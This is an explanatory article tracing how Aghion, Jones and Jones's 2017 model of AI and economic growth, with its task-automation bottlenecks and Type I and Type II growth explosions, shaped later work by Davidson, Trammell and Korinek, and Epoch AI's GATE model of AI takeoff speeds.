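# How Aghion, Jones and Jones's "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" shaped models of explosive growth and AI takeoff

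## The 2017 paper's model: automated tasks, bottlenecks and two kinds of growth explosion

Economists explain long-run growth in terms of labor, capital (machines, buildings, computers) and technology, meaning the ideas that determine how much a given amount of labor and capital can produce. In the textbook version, machines help workers, but artificial intelligence may replace workers in more and more tasks, including finding new ideas. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) treated AI as the latest stage of two centuries of automation, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip. They then worked out when more automation would leave growth roughly unchanged, when it would speed growth up, and when it would make growth explode.

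Philippe Aghion teaches at the Collège de France, Benjamin Jones at Northwestern University and Charles Jones at Stanford. They presented the paper in Toronto on 14 September 2017, at the *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* conference held by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American network of academic economists. The working paper came out that October and the final version in 2019, as a chapter in the conference volume.

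### What the paper took from earlier work

Most parts of the model predate the 2017 paper. Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) modeled inventions that save labor but require more capital. Aghion and colleagues start from a simple version in which output comes from many tasks. A worker does each task until it is automated, and then a unit of capital does it. Total output is Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where A is technology, K is capital, L is labor, and α reflects the share of tasks that machines do. In the long run, output per worker grows at g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of technology. If technology improves by 1% a year, raising α from one third to two thirds doubles this growth rate from 1.5% to 3%.

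The historical record does not support this. Jones (2025), in slides also titled *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, points out that electricity, engines and computers automated much American work, yet income per person has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year for 150 years. Capital's share of national income was also fairly stable for most of the 20th century. In 2016, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had proposed one way to fix the model, in which research also creates new tasks for people. If it does so as fast as it automates the old ones, the automated fraction stays constant.

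Aghion and colleagues found another fix in the work of William Baumol, who in 1967 described what economists now call the cost disease. Baumol gave the extreme example of a half-hour horn quintet, which always takes five players half an hour because playing it faster would not make it better. The players' wages still have to keep pace with wages in industries where productivity rises, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Spending shifts toward whatever improves slowly. Farming's share of the economy, by contrast, shrank toward zero as its productivity soared.

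### Automating the production of goods

Picture output as needing a continuous range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. Machines do a fraction b of them and people do the rest. Spread the capital evenly and each machine task gets K/b; spread the labor evenly and each human task gets L/(1−b). What remains is to say how the tasks combine, and this depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ: how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Aghion and colleagues set σ below 1, which makes every task essential. They call this a "weak link" production function, because the scarcest tasks limit the whole. In symbols,

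Y = A·[b·(K/b)^ρ + (1−b)·(L/(1−b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

and, after collecting the terms in b,

Y = A·[b^(1−ρ)·K^ρ + (1−b)^(1−ρ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The exponent ρ is related to σ by σ = 1/(1−ρ), so it is negative whenever σ is below 1. A large number raised to a negative power is small, so as capital accumulates, its term in the brackets approaches zero and the labor term alone determines output.

For example, if σ = 1/2 (so ρ = −1) and A = L = 1, the formula becomes Y = 1/(b²/K + (1−b)²).

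| Fraction automated (b) | Labor per human task | Output with K = 100 | Output with unlimited capital | Capital share with K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | about 4 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 55 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 101 | 10,000 | 99% |

With half the tasks automated, this economy already produces nearly as much as it could with any number of machines, so doubling its capital would add only half a percent to output. Automating more tasks raises output far more, because the one unit of labor then has fewer tasks to cover and each of them gets more of it.

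Aghion and colleagues make the point by rewriting the formula as Y = A·F(BK, CL), where B multiplies the effect of capital and C the effect of labor. As machines spread over more tasks and b rises, C rises and B falls. In the example, C equals 1/(1−b)², which gives the ceilings in the table, while B falls from 4 toward 1. Automation therefore acts like an improvement in workers combined with a dilution of capital. They call this surprising because one would expect automation to act like an improvement in machines, as it would if σ were above 1.

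Automation raises output only as long as each machine task has more capital than each human task has labor. In the last row of the table, where b = 0.99, each machine task has 101 units of capital and each human task has 100 units of labor, so the gains from further automation are about to run out. Automating the final 1% of tasks with the same 100 units of capital would lower output slightly, to 100. Output can approach the ceiling of 10,000 only if the economy keeps accumulating capital.

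### Steady growth with almost everything automated

Workers' share of income depends on how quickly tasks are automated relative to how quickly capital accumulates. Automating more tasks raises the capital share, while accumulating more capital lowers it because machine-made output gets so cheap that people spend a smaller part of their income on it. In the example with b = 0.9, increasing capital from 100 to 1,000 units cuts the capital share from 45% to about 7%.

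In the paper's best-known result, the two balance when a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks is automated each year. The fraction left to people shrinks exponentially, labor per remaining task grows exponentially, and C grows at the rate θ/(1−σ). This has the same effect on the rest of the economy as steady improvement in labor, which is the standard way to get steady growth. With σ = 1/2, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year yields long-run growth of 2% a year. Half of all tasks would be automated after about 70 years and nine tenths after about 230.

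In their simulation, b approaches 1, growth stabilizes, and the capital share levels off at around one third. Labor keeps two thirds of income even as its share of the work shrinks toward zero, because the tasks it still does are scarce and essential and therefore highly priced. The capital share approaches (s/(g+δ))^ρ, where s is the fraction of output invested, g here is the growth rate of output, and δ is the depreciation rate of capital. With ρ = −1, investment of 21%, growth of 2% and depreciation of 5%, this limit is exactly one third.

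In a 2023 evaluation of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, the economist Philip Trammell thought this model belonged in all but the most elementary introductions to growth theory. He thought so because it reconciles automation, simply and intuitively, with the historical record of steady growth and stable income shares, whereas Zeira's model had predicted that both growth and the capital share would keep rising. Trammell also saw the model as a powerful argument for expecting "more of the same" from AI for the foreseeable future, because arguably the most reasonable simple account of past automation permits nearly complete automation without any break in the trend.

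It rests on some delicate assumptions. If θ is too high relative to investment, capital per task falls behind labor per task, and capital becomes the scarce input and ends up with all the income. Automation also has to be the only kind of technical progress. If tractors and computers also get better, growth and factor shares generally can't both stay steady. In one simulation, Aghion and colleagues let general technology improve by 2% a year and choose the pace of automation that keeps the capital share constant, and growth accelerates. In another, they switch automation on and off every 30 years, which produces results a bit like recent American data. Trammell found this second simulation rather ad hoc.

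Charles Jones has since noted that the steady path appears only as b approaches 1, so it is unclear whether it describes the United States or any other present-day economy. He points to a 2024 model by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu, in which machines improve at the same rate as automation spreads and growth can be steady with b well below 1. An odd result of that model is that capital's share falls to zero if computers keep getting cheaper after nearly everything is automated.

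### Automating the production of ideas

In everything so far, technology improves on its own or not at all. Next, Aghion and colleagues apply the same task model to research. Goods now need only labor and ideas, Y = A·L, and new ideas arrive according to

dA/dt = A^φ·F(BK, CS),

where S is the number of researchers, and B and C have the same meaning as before. The parameter φ comes from Jones (1995), a model of growth through research by the same Charles Jones. It describes how the existing stock of ideas affects the finding of new ones. When φ equals 1, a constant research effort gives constant percentage growth. Below 1, research effort has to keep growing or growth dies away, and the lower φ is, the faster effort must grow.

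A single burst of research automation, with σ below 1 and φ below 1, makes the economy richer but does not change its long-run growth rate: the researchers are still the scarce input. Steady automation of a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks does change it. Long-run growth in ideas becomes

g_A = (g_C + g_S)/(1−φ),

where g_S is growth in the number of researchers and g_C the contribution of automation, again θ/(1−σ). In Jones (1995) g_C was zero, so growth depended in the end on population. With automation, a fixed number of researchers can sustain growth, since they concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If g_C is 2% and φ is 1/2, ideas grow at 4% a year with no new researchers at all. (The formula requires capital to grow faster than C times S; a positive φ is enough for this.)

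Computers have been automating research for decades, so present growth already includes g_C, and as Jones notes in the slides, only faster automation would raise it. The result is therefore not a forecast that AI will add to present growth. Trammell objects that the paper takes the pace of research automation as given, although automation presumably comes out of research too. If the model makes automation depend on research, growth becomes explosive for some parameter values.

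### Two kinds of explosion and four ways to get one

Writers on AI had long predicted a "singularity" without agreeing on what it was, and Aghion and colleagues separated two meanings. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They read the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity around 2045, as predicting Type I, and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge as predicting Type II.

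Infinite output is impossible. Trammell replies that eternal exponential growth is impossible too, and that the labels are useful for showing when AI should speed up growth and by how much.

Their simplest route to an explosion is to automate every task in the production of goods. Production then needs no labor, output becomes Y = A·K, and the growth rate is g + s·A − δ, where g is again the growth rate of technology. Machines build more machines, and do so faster as technology improves. If A starts at one third and technology grows at 2%, with the investment rate s and depreciation rate δ used above, output initially grows at 4% a year. Growth reaches 11% when A has doubled, after about 35 years, and 25% when A has doubled again. This is a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate keeps rising with A. Trammell adds that technology need not grow exponentially for this to happen, because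 with a constant population and the Jones idea function, A rises more slowly but still without limit, and so does the growth rate.

The economist Seth Benzell, the other reviewer for The Unjournal, objected to the assumption of a fixed investment rate, which all of this depends on. In models where the young save out of their wages and the old spend, automation moves income from savers to spenders. Investment can then fall enough to leave later generations poorer.

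Automating every research task has a more drastic effect, even if people still make all the goods. The idea equation becomes dA/dt = K·A^φ. Since capital grows along with ideas, Aghion and colleagues explain the behavior with a simpler equation, dA/dt = A^(1+φ). For positive φ, its solution becomes infinite at time 1/(φ·A₀^φ), where A₀ is the starting stock of ideas. If A₀ = 1 and φ = 1/2, that happens at time 2, and the stock of ideas is 4 at time 1, 400 at time 1.9 and 40,000 at time 1.99. This happens because any number of people or machines can use the same idea at once, so doubling capital and ideas together more than doubles what they produce.

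When σ is below 1, both of these cases need complete automation, because any task left to people would hold back the rest. When σ equals 1, no single task limits output, and a Type II explosion can happen while people still do part of the work. Ideas raise output, output becomes capital, and capital helps produce more ideas. If machines do a large enough share of the tasks in goods production and research, each round of this loop brings a larger percentage increase than the last. The threshold depends on φ and the two shares, and Trammell has since repaired a faulty step in its proof.

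In the futurists' version of a growth explosion, intelligence explodes first. Aghion and colleagues give AI a cognitive productivity that improves itself, following the same kind of equation as above, so that it becomes infinite at a finite date. If physical tasks are essential, which they consider uncontroversial, unlimited thinking does little for production directly. For output to explode too, AI research would have to raise productivity at physical tasks without limit. One can write an equation in which this happens, but one can just as easily assume a firm physical maximum.

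### What could prevent an explosion

The simplest obstacle to a growth explosion is that AI may never be able to do some essential task. In that case, growth could still be faster than it is now, but the explosions that require full automation would be impossible.

Ideas may also get harder to find. In the simplified equation, growth explodes only if φ is positive. It is steady if φ is zero and slows down if φ is negative. Aghion, Jones and Jones cite evidence that innovation has been getting harder on average, and they distinguish two reasons. One is the burden of knowledge, which means that a researcher must learn ever more before reaching the frontier. An AI able to absorb far more of the literature might not have this problem. The other is that the easy discoveries are made first, as in a pond that people have fished for years. AI might improve the fishing, they write, but "it wouldn't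 change what is in the pond".

How much this obstacle can limit growth depends on what else machines do. Trammell drew a conclusion from the paper's partial-automation example that Aghion, Jones and Jones never quite state: if machines do everything in both goods production and research, the model gives a Type II explosion however fast ideas get harder to find. But the Jones idea function is disputed. Trammell's later essay, *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation*, describes a rival school of growth theory in which extra researchers don't speed up growth because they spread out over an ever-wider range of products. On one version of that view, even full automation would give only a Type I explosion. Trammell still thinks that ideas getting harder to find explains most of the slowdown in progress per unit of research.

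Physical limits would constrain even a superintelligence that had automated everything. Computing speed rose by a factor of about 100 billion between Colossus, the British code-breaking machine of 1943, and the fastest supercomputer of 2016. Power plants improved modestly over the same period, and thermodynamics limits how efficient they can become. When σ is below 1, the tasks that improve slowly limit output. In the table above, unlimited productivity in 90% of tasks raises output to 100, where it stays until something improves in the other 10%. Aghion and colleagues gave computing as a cautionary example, since decades of rapid progress in it had not made the economy grow faster.

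The remaining obstacle is incentives. An appendix models innovation as two steps: a new general technology arrives, which AI can hasten, and then human researchers develop a product that uses it. Whoever succeeds earns monopoly profits until the next technology makes the product obsolete. The faster new technologies arrive, the shorter that period, and in the limit nobody finds the human step worth paying for and growth falls to zero. Aghion, Jones and Jones doubt it would go that far. If machines can also do the second step, growth explodes after all. And if hastening the first step costs money, firms would stop paying for it once nobody was turning the new technologies into products.

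## When automation makes growth explode: the paper's condition in Davidson's report and Trammell and Korinek's survey

Later authors have put numbers into one of the 2017 paper's routes to an explosion, the one in which people still do part of the work. It assumes that σ equals 1. Goods production is then Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), and machines have a share in research too. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to

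K^ξ·A^(φ−1),

where ξ reflects the share of research tasks that machines do, as α does for goods.

Suppose capital stays proportional to output, as it does in a steadily growing economy that invests a constant fraction of its income. Then K is proportional to A·K^α, and solving for K makes it proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the expression above makes the growth rate of ideas proportional to

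A^(ξ/(1−α) − (1−φ)).

If the exponent is positive, every improvement in technology makes the next one come faster, and the result is a Type II explosion. If it is zero, growth is steady, and if it is negative, growth fades unless the number of researchers keeps rising. An explosion therefore requires

ξ/(1−α) > 1−φ.

The left side is the strength of the loop from ideas to output to capital and back to ideas. The right side is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb gave the usual estimate of it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They used about 80 years of American data on research effort and productivity to estimate φ at about −2, assuming that doubling research effort doubles the flow of ideas. That makes the right side about 3. If α and ξ are both 1/3, the left side is 0.5, far too small for growth to explode. The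 two sides are equal when α and ξ are both 3/4.

| φ | 1−φ | Value that α and ξ must both exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| −2 | 3 | 3/4 |
| −9 | 10 | 10/11 |

Just past the threshold, an explosion can still be centuries away. If φ = −2 and technology initially improves by 1% a year, output becomes infinite after about 600 years when α and ξ are both 0.76, and after about 100 years when both are 0.8.

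Automating goods production can also raise the left side further than automating research can. As α approaches 1, the left side rises without limit, so with α at 0.95, machines need a share of only 0.15 in research to reach the threshold of 3. If people make all the goods (α = 0), even fully automated research (ξ = 1) brings the left side up to just 1, so automating research alone meets the condition only if φ is positive.

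### The proof and Trammell's evaluation

The derivation above is a shortcut, because capital can't stay proportional to output once growth accelerates. To prove the condition properly, Aghion, Jones and Jones multiplied the growth rates of capital and ideas, then argued that ideas must eventually grow at least as fast as some positive power of A, which is enough for a Type II explosion. Trammell found that the last step was wrong and supplied a correct proof, so the condition still holds. In the margin of the copy on his website, Jones credits Trammell with the correction and links to a proof by OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which he calls elegant.

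While writing his evaluation for The Unjournal, Trammell found five errors besides the five already corrected in the online copy. None of them overturned the paper's central conclusions, and he was more concerned about what it left out. As the table shows, full automation of goods and research gives a Type II explosion however low φ is, because some value of α and ξ below 1 is always high enough. Trammell thought the paper could have made this its headline result. He also complained that it ends with the obstacles to an explosion, and wondered if Aghion, Jones and Jones feared that economists would react badly to models in which machines ever thoroughly replace people. He still gave the paper 92 out of 100 and called it the best economics paper so far on its subject. Aghion, Jones and Jones replied in February 2023 that the two evaluators had made many excellent points and that "we agree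 with them all".

### Davidson's report

By then the condition had appeared in Davidson's (2021) *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a long report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how soon AI might transform the world. Davidson examined whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated about an 80% chance of AI that raises growth to 20–30% a year by 2100, and Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss such an estimate.

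Davidson's main argument comes from older models of very long-run growth, by Michael Kremer and Charles Jones among others, rather than from the 2017 paper. In these models, more output supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output again. This loop made growth accelerate for thousands of years. It broke after about 1880, when people in rich countries began having fewer children as they got richer. AI that can replace workers would restore it, because output can pay for more AI.

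Davidson uses the 2017 paper to examine how much automation explosive growth would require and what could prevent it. In an appendix, he works out the condition for an explosion in the paper's partial-automation example, adding land to be conservative. With a capital share of 40% in both goods and research, the left side of the condition is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, but it must exceed 3 for growth to explode. That would require a capital share above 75%. On current trends, he thought this unlikely within a couple of decades but possible by the end of the century.

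He gave this calculation limited weight, because the threshold exists only when σ is exactly 1. When he lets σ between capital and labor vary, what matters is whether it is above or below 1, and where. Leaving land out again, his results are:

| Where σ is above 1 | Growth keeps accelerating | With φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither goods nor research | only if φ is above 1 | no |
| Research only | if φ is above 0 | no |
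| Goods only | always | yes |
| Both | always | yes |

If land takes a tenth of the income in each sector, the last case still meets the condition, since 0.9/0.1 = 9, well above 3. The "goods only" case no longer meets it, so growth there may still rise, but not without limit.

Davidson gave the most weight to a view that uses the paper's task model. In that model, growth could reach 30% if AI makes automation fast enough. He listed several weaknesses of the model: it doesn't explain where automation comes from, it assumes that workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks, and adding a new task to it can only lower output.

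Davidson also uses the paper to explain why AI might cause explosive growth when earlier automation did not. Past automation always left people with essential tasks, which held growth back. Following the 2017 paper and work by Jakub Growiec, he expects full automation to have a different kind of effect from partial automation.

Three of the objections that Davidson found partly convincing also come from Aghion and colleagues:

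- **Some essential task may resist automation.** Davidson answers that growth can keep accelerating without full automation, provided that machines also improve. People would have to automate half of the remaining tasks in one year, two thirds in the next, then three quarters, and so on. Even if a task such as caring for people stays human forever, it might be a small part of the economy for a long time, while everything else grows explosively.
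- **Physical limits may cap productivity.** A fully automated economy at its ceiling would still grow at s·A − δ, which could be fast. Davidson adds that no essential task has permanently capped productivity so far, although the economy contains a huge number of them. That is weak evidence about growth of 30%, since it comes from economies growing at a small fraction of that rate.
- **Ideas may get harder to find too quickly.** With φ at −2, automated research alone doesn't cause an explosion. Davidson's main reply is that automating a task is itself a research problem, so automated research would probably lead to automated production. He also cites estimates of φ for computing that are well above the average for the economy, at 0.8 for hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software.

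Davidson responds to the objection that infinite output is absurd by saying that models can be useful up to the point where they break down. He also points out that output stays finite in the paper's Type I example.

Davidson concludes that explosive growth this century is plausible but far from certain. He puts the chance that sufficiently advanced AI is developed in time at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than one third, for a combined chance of more than 10%. In his summary of a later appendix, he gives an overall estimate of about 30%. Without such AI, he expects growth to slow as population growth slows.

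### Benjamin Jones's review

Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones both commented on the report, and Benjamin Jones also reviewed it. He found it balanced and clear but thought 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise could not be ruled out. Benjamin Jones objected that this ratio depends on a poorly known starting point. If ancient growth was close to zero, the ratio could be almost anything, so he considered the rise of about three percentage points the more robust fact. He added that 25 years of 30% growth would make people roughly 1,000 times richer, while American incomes today are only about 100 times what a person needs to survive.

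Most of his doubts concerned bottlenecks. In 2018, a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine, but agriculture has shrunk to a couple of percent of the American economy, so gains like this barely affect total output. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but more of them wouldn't get anybody across town faster. That would require a new kind of vehicle, and the experiments needed to invent one take time. (Benjamin Jones returned to bottlenecks in research in 2025.) He also expected political resistance from workers and from the owners of equipment that new technology would make worthless.

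Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth with the same arguments. He also suggested ways to raise incomes without rebuilding everything. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, so output would rise a hundredfold if AI let everyone consume what a person with $1 million a year consumes now. Benjamin Jones thought this was a different question. He argued that poor countries fail to use technology that already exists, mostly because of bad government, and he saw no account of how AI would solve that.

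The two also disagreed about how much AI could raise income. Benjamin Jones said that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%, assuming the usual value for the bottleneck. Davidson took σ = 2/3 as standard and got a fourfold increase. With σ = 1/2, output would double. Spread over five years, a fourfold increase is growth of about 32% a year, while a 50% increase is about 8%, so whether AI could cause even a short burst of explosive growth depends heavily on σ. They agreed more about duration. Benjamin Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a century of it, which would multiply income by 250 billion, and Davidson agreed that such growth becomes less plausible the longer it lasts.

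### Trammell and Korinek's survey

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, compare the 2017 paper with the other main models of AI and growth. The Global Priorities Institute, a research center at Oxford, announced an early version in February 2021, subtitled "a guide to the vast range of possibilities". NBER issued the survey as a working paper in October 2023, and the *Annual Review of Economics* published it in 2026. Its findings became firmer between versions. According to the 2023 abstract, automating production "typically" speeds up growth. According to a September 2025 revision, fully automating production would "robustly" raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not.

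Trammell and Korinek base three parts of their survey on the 2017 paper. They use its task model to explain how automation can raise output while keeping growth steady, and cite its appendix on how AI could weaken the incentive to innovate. They also use its partial-automation example, in the form derived above, for the case in which machines do more in both sectors. Other parts of the survey draw on different work, such as Robin Hanson's 2001 argument that if machines able to do every job can be built at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying.

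They argue that production is the more robust route because machines that can build machines can multiply without new ideas. Output then grows exponentially even if technology is fixed. If technology improves, the result is the 2017 paper's Type I explosion, however quickly ideas get harder to find. Land and other natural resources weaken this result, but their share of income is below 5%. At 5%, the growth rate would not explode but would permanently rise more than tenfold.

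The effect of automating research, by contrast, depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish. Trammell and Korinek add a parameter, λ, for how much the flow of ideas increases with research effort. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for one another. When machines do all the research and people remain essential in production, growth explodes only if λ/(1−φ) is above 1. Bloom and co-authors estimate this ratio at about one third. (They can't measure λ and φ separately, so a φ of −2 assumes that λ is 1.) On that estimate, automating research would only raise long-run growth in technology from a third of the rate of population growth to a half.

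This estimate of the ratio may be too low for machines, though. A large AI system might use extra computing power better than a large group of researchers uses extra colleagues. AI companies can also copy their best model, while a growing human research workforce has to take in less able people. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu corrected for this decline in average ability and put the ratio at about 3/5. That is still below 1, but it makes the explosion condition much easier to meet if capital has a share in production and σ there equals 1. With fully automated research, α must then be above 2/3 on the estimate by Bloom and co-authors, but only above 0.4 on Ekerdt and Wu's. Davidson used 0.4 as the present capital share.

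Automated research could also speed up growth for a while without making it explode. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software matched the efficiency of the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Like Davidson, they expect such a burst of research to bring forward the automation of production, after which the slower returns to research would matter much less.

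The estimates for AI research are higher. Chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the number of people working to improve it, which suggests a ratio of about 5, and estimates for software are above 1. In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek generalize the explosion condition to a model in which better hardware and better software both increase the number of virtual researchers. In the simple case where that number is proportional to chip quality times software quality, growth explodes when the ratios for the two fields add up to more than 1. For example, two fields with ratios of 0.6 would explode together, even though each would slow down alone.

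Trammell and Korinek caution that the figure for chips assumes no help from progress in other industries. Research may also need information that only real economic activity produces, such as what people learn on the job. In that case, even a huge number of virtual researchers would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy to grow.

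## Simulating automation task by task: Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model and Epoch's GATE

In their 2017 task model, Aghion, Jones and Jones choose the path of b, the fraction of tasks that are automated. Benzell thought this was the right level of detail for a paper with such general aims, but forecasters can't use the model to tell how fast b will rise. Later models tie b to computing power.

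### The race between automation and capital

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), rank tasks by complexity and let technology automate ever more complex ones. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can.) The path of b, the share of tasks automated, then depends on how many tasks there are at each level of complexity. Suppose the maximum complexity machines can handle rises by a constant percentage a year. If the share of tasks above any level of complexity falls as a power of that level, there is a long tail of very hard tasks, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, as on the 2017 paper's steady path. If there is a most complex task, machines eventually perform every task.

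Wages depend on whether capital keeps up with automation. In the earlier example with σ = 1/2 and 100 units of capital, the wage is about 4 when b is 0.5, about 31 when b is 0.9, and only about 1 when b is 0.99. Workers gain at first because the tasks they still do are scarce, but they lose once they crowd into so few tasks that labor there becomes abundant. With 10,000 units of capital, the wage at b = 0.99 would be about 2,550. So wages can fall well before AI has automated everything if automation outpaces investment. Korinek and Suh find that wages eventually collapse in the scenarios where AI can do every task within five or 20 years, but may rise forever if there is a long enough tail of tasks that are hard to automate.

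### Davidson's loop

Korinek and Suh take technological progress as given. In Davidson's (2023) *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, also written for Open Philanthropy, automation funds and speeds up further automation.

The loop starts with spending on the largest training run, the computation in which an AI system learns from data. The run's effective compute is the product of the dollars spent on chips, the operations each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the software. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do. Davidson's best guess was that training AI to perform all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 software, and that training it to perform a fifth of them would take 10³². The largest run at the time had used about 3×10²⁴.

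Once AI can do a task and there are enough chips to run it, AI takes over the task and people move to the remaining ones. This raises output in the general economy, in chip research and in software research. A bigger economy buys more chips, while research makes computation cheaper and software more efficient. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative research spending led to roughly five doublings of operations per dollar for chips and about 1.25 doublings of efficiency for software. The next training run is therefore larger, and AI takes over more tasks, which raises output again.

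The step from automated tasks to output uses a standard task formula. If T_i is the amount of work done on task i, all the tasks together produce

T = [∫₀¹ T_i^ρ di]^(1/ρ).

Davidson sets ρ at −0.5, so σ is 2/3. When AI automates a fraction b of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by 1/(1−b) as long as AI keeps pace with them. With unlimited AI workers, the multiple is

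1/(1−b)^(1−1/ρ),

or 1/(1−b)³ when ρ is −0.5. Automating half of all tasks thus raises output between twofold and eightfold.

With ρ = −1, the same expression gives the ceilings in the table for the 2017 paper's model. But the shared formula doesn't prove that Davidson's version came from that paper. He describes it as adapted from the economic literature on automation and says it is most like a model that Robin Hanson published in 2000.

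The full simulation adds tasks that only machines and equipment can do. If unlimited AI workers did all the cognitive work but the economy had no extra capital, output would rise only about sixfold and progress in chip research about a hundredfold. Davidson called these figures a wild guess. In software research, the computing power needed for experiments limits progress in the same way.

### Three years from 20% to 100%

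Davidson defines takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. The definition thus concerns what AI could automate, and firms might take much longer to actually automate those tasks.

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
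|---|---|
| Simple model: more investment, no help from AI | 8 years |
| Full model: more investment, no help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model with automation, best-guess values | 5 years |
| Full model with automation, median of 10,000 simulations | 3 years |

Going from 10³² to 10³⁶ operations takes four tenfold increases. Rising investment alone would bring one about every two years, for a total of about eight years. The full model adds delays that lengthen this to 12 years, and automation then shortens it to five.

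The median is lower still for two reasons. Davidson discarded combinations of values implying that AI could already automate a noticeable part of the economy, which narrowed the typical gap between 20% and 100%. He also allowed for research being easier to automate than other work. A tenth of the simulations gave a takeoff of less than 0.8 years, and another tenth gave more than 12.5. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, he kept three years as his median.

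These forecasts date from June 2023, and the website that hosts them now carries a warning that some content may be outdated. In the median simulation, AI became able to automate all cognitive tasks in 2043. When the guess for the computation required was lowered to center on about 10³¹ operations, the date moved to 2034 and takeoff lasted less than two years.

Davidson has since concentrated on software. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), he and Tom Houlden examined what happens once AI has fully automated AI research. They estimated a roughly 60% chance that better software alone would then produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. These figures don't directly replace the earlier three-year estimate, because they start from a later point and leave out the wider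 economy.

### GATE's three modules

The research group Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's model and put it online in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Two years later it released its own, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) describe in *GATE*.

GATE's first module turns spending on chips, chip research and software research into effective compute. For both kinds of research, Erdil and colleagues adapt the idea function of Jones (1995), with spending as the input. The ratio λ/(1−φ) is about 5.2 for chips and 1.25 for software, close to Davidson's figures. Better software improves every existing chip, while better chip design improves only new ones, a distinction that the economist Ben Golub praised in a review for Epoch AI. Costs rise steeply when the stock of chips grows quickly, and 30% of the stock wears out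 each year. By default, chips can become at most 100,000 times as efficient as in 2025, and software at most 10,000 times.

The second module turns effective compute into automation, a step that Erdil and colleagues credit to Davidson. Full automation takes about 10³⁶·⁵ operations. Each of roughly the last six tenfold increases before that point automates the same number of additional tasks. Using more compute when a system runs can partly replace training: 100,000 times as much has the same effect as a training run about 300 times as large. The remaining compute runs "digital workers", and the hardest tasks need a billion times as much compute per worker as the easiest.

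In the third module, digital and human workers produce output together with ordinary capital:

Y = A·K^0.35·T^0.65.

T combines tasks as in Davidson's model, but with ρ at −0.65, which makes σ about 0.61. Erdil and colleagues got this value by averaging the ends of a published range for σ, 0.45 to 0.87. But those estimates are of how easily capital and labor substitute for each other in the whole economy, which may be quite different from how easily one task can make up for another.

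GATE resembles the 2017 paper's model with computing power added, but it leaves out AI's effect on research in general, the topic it cites the paper for. It holds technology outside AI, A, constant. According to GATE, growth would often become hyperbolic and future consumption unbounded if AI could improve A, making the model hard to solve. With A fixed, a fully automated GATE economy behaves like the paper's Y = A·K. It grows fast, but the growth rate doesn't explode.

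Davidson doesn't model AI doing general research either, but in his model AI does perform tasks in chip and software research. In GATE, AI only raises the output that pays for this research. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, therefore say that GATE can't produce the usual kind of software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself rapidly without much economic growth.

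### How much to invest

Benzell called the constant investment rate in the 2017 paper an important oversight, because neither of the two standard ways of modeling saving, with a single long-lived household or with overlapping generations, justifies it. He pointed to Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel*, in which, as he reads it, society has highly capable robots but stays poor because its government saves and reinvests too little. A constant saving rate rules out such a case.

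Davidson's model assumes a path for AI investment instead of deriving it from a saving decision. He assumes that the world "wakes up" when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. Growth in the labor and capital used in chip research then jumps from 4% to 17% a year, and the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run triples annually until it reaches a cap. He based these rates on past surges, such as American defense and space research after the Second World War, and called the assumptions "hacky". They keep investment within the range of past experience but don't establish whether it would be worthwhile.

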